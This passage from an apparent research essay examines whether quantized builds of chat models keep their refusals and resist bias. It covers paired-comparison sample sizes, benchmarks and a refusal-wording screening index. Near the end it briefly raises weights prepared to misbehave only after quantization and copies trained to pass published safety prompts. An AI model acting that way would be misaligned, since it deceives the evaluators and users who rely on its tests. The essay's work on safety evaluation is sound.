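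Xu, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Perplexity*, asked more broadly that safety assessment become part of developing any compressed model. In their tests, quantization mostly left a model's biases unchanged, while pruning did much more damage.

The evidence from 2024 thus gave little reason to worry about ordinary 4-bit builds. Later work has strengthened the case for testing them. Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, examined bias in three chat models at five levels of precision. Both work at Meta but wrote in a personal capacity. They used 12,148 questions about people from different social groups. The text never contains enough information for an answer, so the right choice is always "unknown". Each model answered each question five times. The researchers then took the questions on which the 16-bit model had never chosen the stereotyped answer, and counted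 how often a compressed copy chose it at least once:

| Model | 8-bit | 4-bit | 3-bit | Rise in perplexity at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.5% | 3.4% | 21.1% | 10.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.9% | 5.6% | 17.7% | 2.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.1% | 2.2% | 6.0% | 4.0% |

Rath and Maliakkal want anyone who compresses a model to test explicitly for new biases before deployment, because perplexity doesn't reveal them. Mistral-7B is a good example. Phi-3.5-mini is not, since a 10.5% rise in perplexity would worry most people. (The paper's abstract puts the rise at under 3% for all three models, which contradicts its own table.)

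The count can also only go up, because it starts from questions to which the original model gave no stereotyped answers. Where the original had always chosen the stereotype, the 3-bit copies chose it less often. The overall share of stereotyped answers still rose clearly at 3 bits, from 17.5% to 24.2%. The one-way count for the 4-bit copies is weaker evidence.

The two studies of refusals in 4-bit copies led to more specific advice. Kadadekar wants teams to test quality and safety in parallel, so that they never skip safety tests because of a good quality score. Kaya recommends comparing each 4-bit build with its original, or using 8 bits where memory allows. Using 8 bits often defeats the purpose of compression. At 8.5 bits per weight, Gemma 3 27B would need about 29 GB, too much for the 24 GB graphics card that can hold the 4-bit version.

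These appeals leave open who should run the tests. *You Had One Job* (2025), which presents a new quantization method, states in response to a checklist question about safeguards that "any deployment of compressed LLMs should be evaluated for safety" and other properties in its target domain. This makes testing the responsibility of the company that deploys the model. That company knows its users best, but it usually has neither the private test prompts nor the trained human raters that the developer of an official build has.

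### Benchmarks and reporting templates

A shared benchmark could spare each team from designing its own test. *LLMCBench* (2024) compares compression methods and includes a track for trustworthiness, which its makers added because comparisons of such methods had left it out. The score is

OM = √( ½ · ( E(A′rob / Arob)² + E(A′tru / Atru)² ) ),

where Arob is the original model's accuracy on tests with hostile or unusual text, Atru is its accuracy on tests of truthfulness, A′ marks the compressed model's accuracy on the same tests, and E is the average over all models and datasets. A score of 1 means that compression changed nothing on average.

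The comparison with the original is useful, but the averaging makes the score unsuitable for approving a particular build. If a method raised one model's robustness by 20%, lowered another's by 20%, and left truthfulness unchanged, the score would be about 1, even though the second model had become clearly worse. The benchmark also ranks methods rather than the individual builds that users download. AWQ left the refusals of one of Kaya's models unchanged and weakened those of another, so the owner of the second model would learn very little from a good average for AWQ.

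Reporting templates are a simpler kind of standard. Prasad and Pal complain that safety evaluations usually treat precision and temperature (how randomly the model picks its words) as fixed implementation details. Kadadekar has published a reporting card that covers precision but not temperature. Under it, anyone who cites the screening index from Kadadekar's study should list the model family, the exact model, the quantization format, the AI judge, the prompts and the types of harm. A model card could use much the same list, but it would also need the temperature and the software that ran the test, since both can change a model's answers.

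### From one sentence to recertification

The possible obligations differ greatly in cost:

| Obligation | Work for the developer | What a user of the 4-bit build learns |
|---|---|---|
| State the tested precision | One sentence, no new tests | Whether the published results describe this build |
| Publish a paired comparison | A few thousand answers per build | Whether refusals changed noticeably |
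| Repeat the full safety suite | All automatic tests, red-teaming and human ratings again | How the build does on everything the developer tests |
| Recertify each build | The full suite and outside approval before release | That someone other than the developer accepted the results |

OpenAI has shown with gpt-oss that the first obligation is easy to meet. This obligation would have removed most of the uncertainty about Google's Gemma 3 card. A developer that had tested only the 16-bit model would have to say so, which might embarrass the company but would not otherwise harm it.

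Running the full suite of safety tests on every compressed build is hard to justify, because much of it measures dangerous capabilities, which rounding a model's weights is unlikely to increase. Recertification is also difficult to require. The state laws in California, New York and Illinois require reports rather than approval, so the original model has no certificate to renew, and a regulator would first have to create one.

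A staged rule would make better use of the money. The developer would publish a paired comparison for every official build and repeat the full behavioural tests only if the comparison showed a large change. Whether a change is large depends on the starting refusal rate. A fall from 50% to 45% makes harmful answers 10% more common, while a fall from 98% to 93% makes them three and a half times as common. A fixed limit of 5 points would treat both cases alike, so the rule should also account for the relative increase in harmful answers.

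### How many prompts a minimal test needs

The number of prompts that a paired comparison needs depends on the size of the shift that the tester wants to detect and on the churn, the share of labels that differ in either direction. The standard approximation is

n = (1.96 · √p + 0.84 · √(p − d²))² / d²,

where n is the number of prompts, p is the churn and d is the shift. The figure 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%. The figure 0.84 gives the test a power of 80%, which means that it will detect a real shift of size d four times out of five.

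For a shift of 5 points when 10% of the labels differ, this gives

n = (1.96 · √0.10 + 0.84 · √0.0975)² / 0.0025 ≈ 311.

About 31 of the 311 labels would then differ. With a 5-point loss of refusals, the 4-bit build alone would comply in about 23 of these cases and the original alone in about 8. Other combinations need the following numbers of prompts:

| Shift to detect | 10% of labels differ | 20% of labels differ |
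|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 76 | 155 |
| 5 points | 310 | 625 |
| 3 points | 870 | 1,740 |
| 2 points | 1,960 | 3,920 |

Testing both builds on the same prompts greatly reduces the number of prompts needed. If a tester used a different set for each build, detecting a change from 50% to 45% would take about 1,560 prompts per build.

The tester has to guess p in advance. In Kaya's main test, between 8% and 18.5% of the labels differed at 4 bits, so 20% is a cautious assumption when the software always picks the most likely token. Random sampling adds more noise. Larsen saw both refusals and compliance on 18–28% of harmful prompts. This isn't a direct estimate of p, because it covers 20 runs per model and p covers only two, but it suggests that anyone who tests with random sampling should plan for more than the minimum or collect several answers per prompt.

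DeepSeek's test set of 1,120 questions would be large enough to detect a 5-point shift under either assumption in the table.

Finding no significant shift doesn't prove that there is none, since a very small test will almost always find nothing. A developer that wants to claim equal safety, as Meta did for its quantized Llama models, needs a stricter rule. Kaya treats two builds as equivalent only if the 90% confidence interval for the shift lies entirely within 5 points of zero. If quantization really has no effect on the rate, a test with an 80% chance of meeting this rule needs

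n = (1.645 + 1.28)² · p / d²,

or about 340 prompts if 10% of the labels differ and 685 if 20% do. It is possible to pass. With 562 requests, Kaya's 4-bit Llama had an interval from −3.0 to +3.0 points in the forced-start test.

A minimal safety test should include prompts that are direct harmful requests, jailbreaks, and harmless requests that look suspicious, in the languages people use with the model. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026), for example, tests responses to harmful requests in English, Korean and Arabic.

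A tester needs 5,625 answers in one language to use 625 prompts of each of the three types and include an 8-bit copy as a control. Kadadekar's safety tests took about 35 hours on graphics processors for 48,603 answers from models with up to about 7 billion weights. At that speed, the test would take about four hours, plus about four more for an AI judge to label the answers. Kadadekar rented a processor for $0.77 an hour, so the total would be roughly $6. The cost may be somewhat higher, because many of Kadadekar's prompts were general-knowledge questions that probably had short answers. Larger models and human labels would also cost more, but Google or Meta could easily afford the test even at a hundred times this price.

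### Kadadekar's screening index

Kadadekar's score for deciding which builds need full testing, based on the wording of refusals, is called the Refusal Template Stability Index. A chat model usually refuses in a few fixed phrases, and in the builds that refused less, the remaining refusals were more varied and also longer. The index measures four such changes. The last column shows them for the GPTQ build of Llama 3.2 1B, which had the largest fall in refusals in the study:

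| Feature | Meaning | Change from the original |
|---|---|---|
| Dominant-prefix share | Share of refusals that begin with the most common opening | −0.335 |
| Unique-prefix rate | Number of different openings divided by the number of refusals | +0.405 |
| Prefix entropy | How evenly the refusals are spread over the openings, from 0 to 1 | +0.319 |
| Refusal length | Average number of tokens in a refusal | +67.9 |

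The index is a weighted sum,

RTSI = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + w₃φ₃ + w₄φ₄,

where φ is the size of each change, rescaled so that the smallest change in the study counts as 0 and the largest as 1. Each weight w depends on how closely that feature followed the loss of refusals across the study's builds. A score below 0.10 means low risk, and a score of 0.40 or more means high risk. The GPTQ build scored 0.43. Kadadekar would send every build at or above 0.10 to direct safety tests, but warns against treating a low score as proof of safety.

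To check the index, Kadadekar left out each of the 45 quantized builds in turn, set the weights from the other 44 and scored the one left out. The index still flagged all ten builds on the danger list and cleared 23 others. This is a weak check because other builds of the same model stayed in the data each time, and Kadadekar had chosen the four features and the limits after looking at all the builds. With only ten dangerous builds, the true detection rate could also be as low as 72%, even if those ten were a random sample.

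A much simpler rule would have worked almost as well. If Kadadekar had sent every AWQ and GPTQ build and every GGUF build below 4 bits to further testing, the rule would have caught the same ten builds and cleared 22 instead of 23, without anyone having to read the refusals. That rule was chosen with the results already known, and Kaya's results suggest that format names are a poor guide elsewhere. But the index has not yet been shown to do better on new builds.

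Kadadekar looked for outside data to check the index but found none suitable. The check needs the full text of refusals from several compressed versions of one model on the same prompts. The most promising public collection, from JailbreakBench, compares two different models. One refused 79 of 100 prompts with the same opening each time, and the other refused none, so there was nothing to compare. The jailbreak answers from Kaya's study could be used, because the models chose their own opening words in that test. Kaya doesn't publish the models' answers to harmful requests but offers them to researchers on request.

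### Objections about cost and futility

Developers publish few enough official compressed builds to test them all, although the same isn't true of all the copies on Hugging Face. Google published seven finished QAT builds of Gemma 4, and Meta published four quantized versions of Llama 3.2. Testing several builds raises the chance of a false alarm, to about 30% for seven independent tests at the 5% level. A developer can correct for this with a stricter threshold, which raises the number of prompts needed from 625 to about 1,000. For Gemma 4, with three types of prompt and the originals and 8-bit controls included, that makes about 51,000 answers. Kadadekar collected nearly as many without outside funding, although from smaller models.

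A duty on developers to test wouldn't cover the many compressed copies that other people make, but developers can still make those copies easier to test. If a developer published a set of prompts with the original model's labels, a volunteer would only have to run the compressed copy on the prompts and apply the same judge to its answers. Kaya has released code and labels in this form. The developer should keep a second set of prompts private, since anyone who knows the published ones can calibrate or train a copy to do well on them. A volunteer who can't run any tests can at least state that the published scores are for the 16-bit model, as one did for Gemma 4 12B.

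**Anyone with the weights can remove the refusals**, and a paired test does not protect against a determined attacker. Its purpose is to inform people who use the model without modifying it. A school that installs a 4-bit chatbot, for example, needs to know whether its refusals still work. Some problems also arise without an attacker. A person who asks an ordinary question can receive a stereotyped answer, which is the kind of bias Rath and Maliakkal measured, and a compressed copy may refuse more harmless requests than the original.

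A minimal comparison can reasonably leave out tests of dangerous capabilities, because the original model's results already indicate the most danger to expect from the compressed version. This reasoning doesn't justify leaving out tests of refusals or bias. It also assumes that nobody has prepared the weights to misbehave only after quantization, which testing the original can't rule out.

One objection to requiring tests is that most 4-bit builds turn out to be fine. Hong and colleagues' 4-bit results support this, as do most of the models that Prasad and Pal tested. But until someone finds a reliable way to predict which builds will change, the direct comparison is the easiest way to find the exceptions. Xu and colleagues, who studied models with a quantized cache, call their own check for lost refusals a "35-minute audit".
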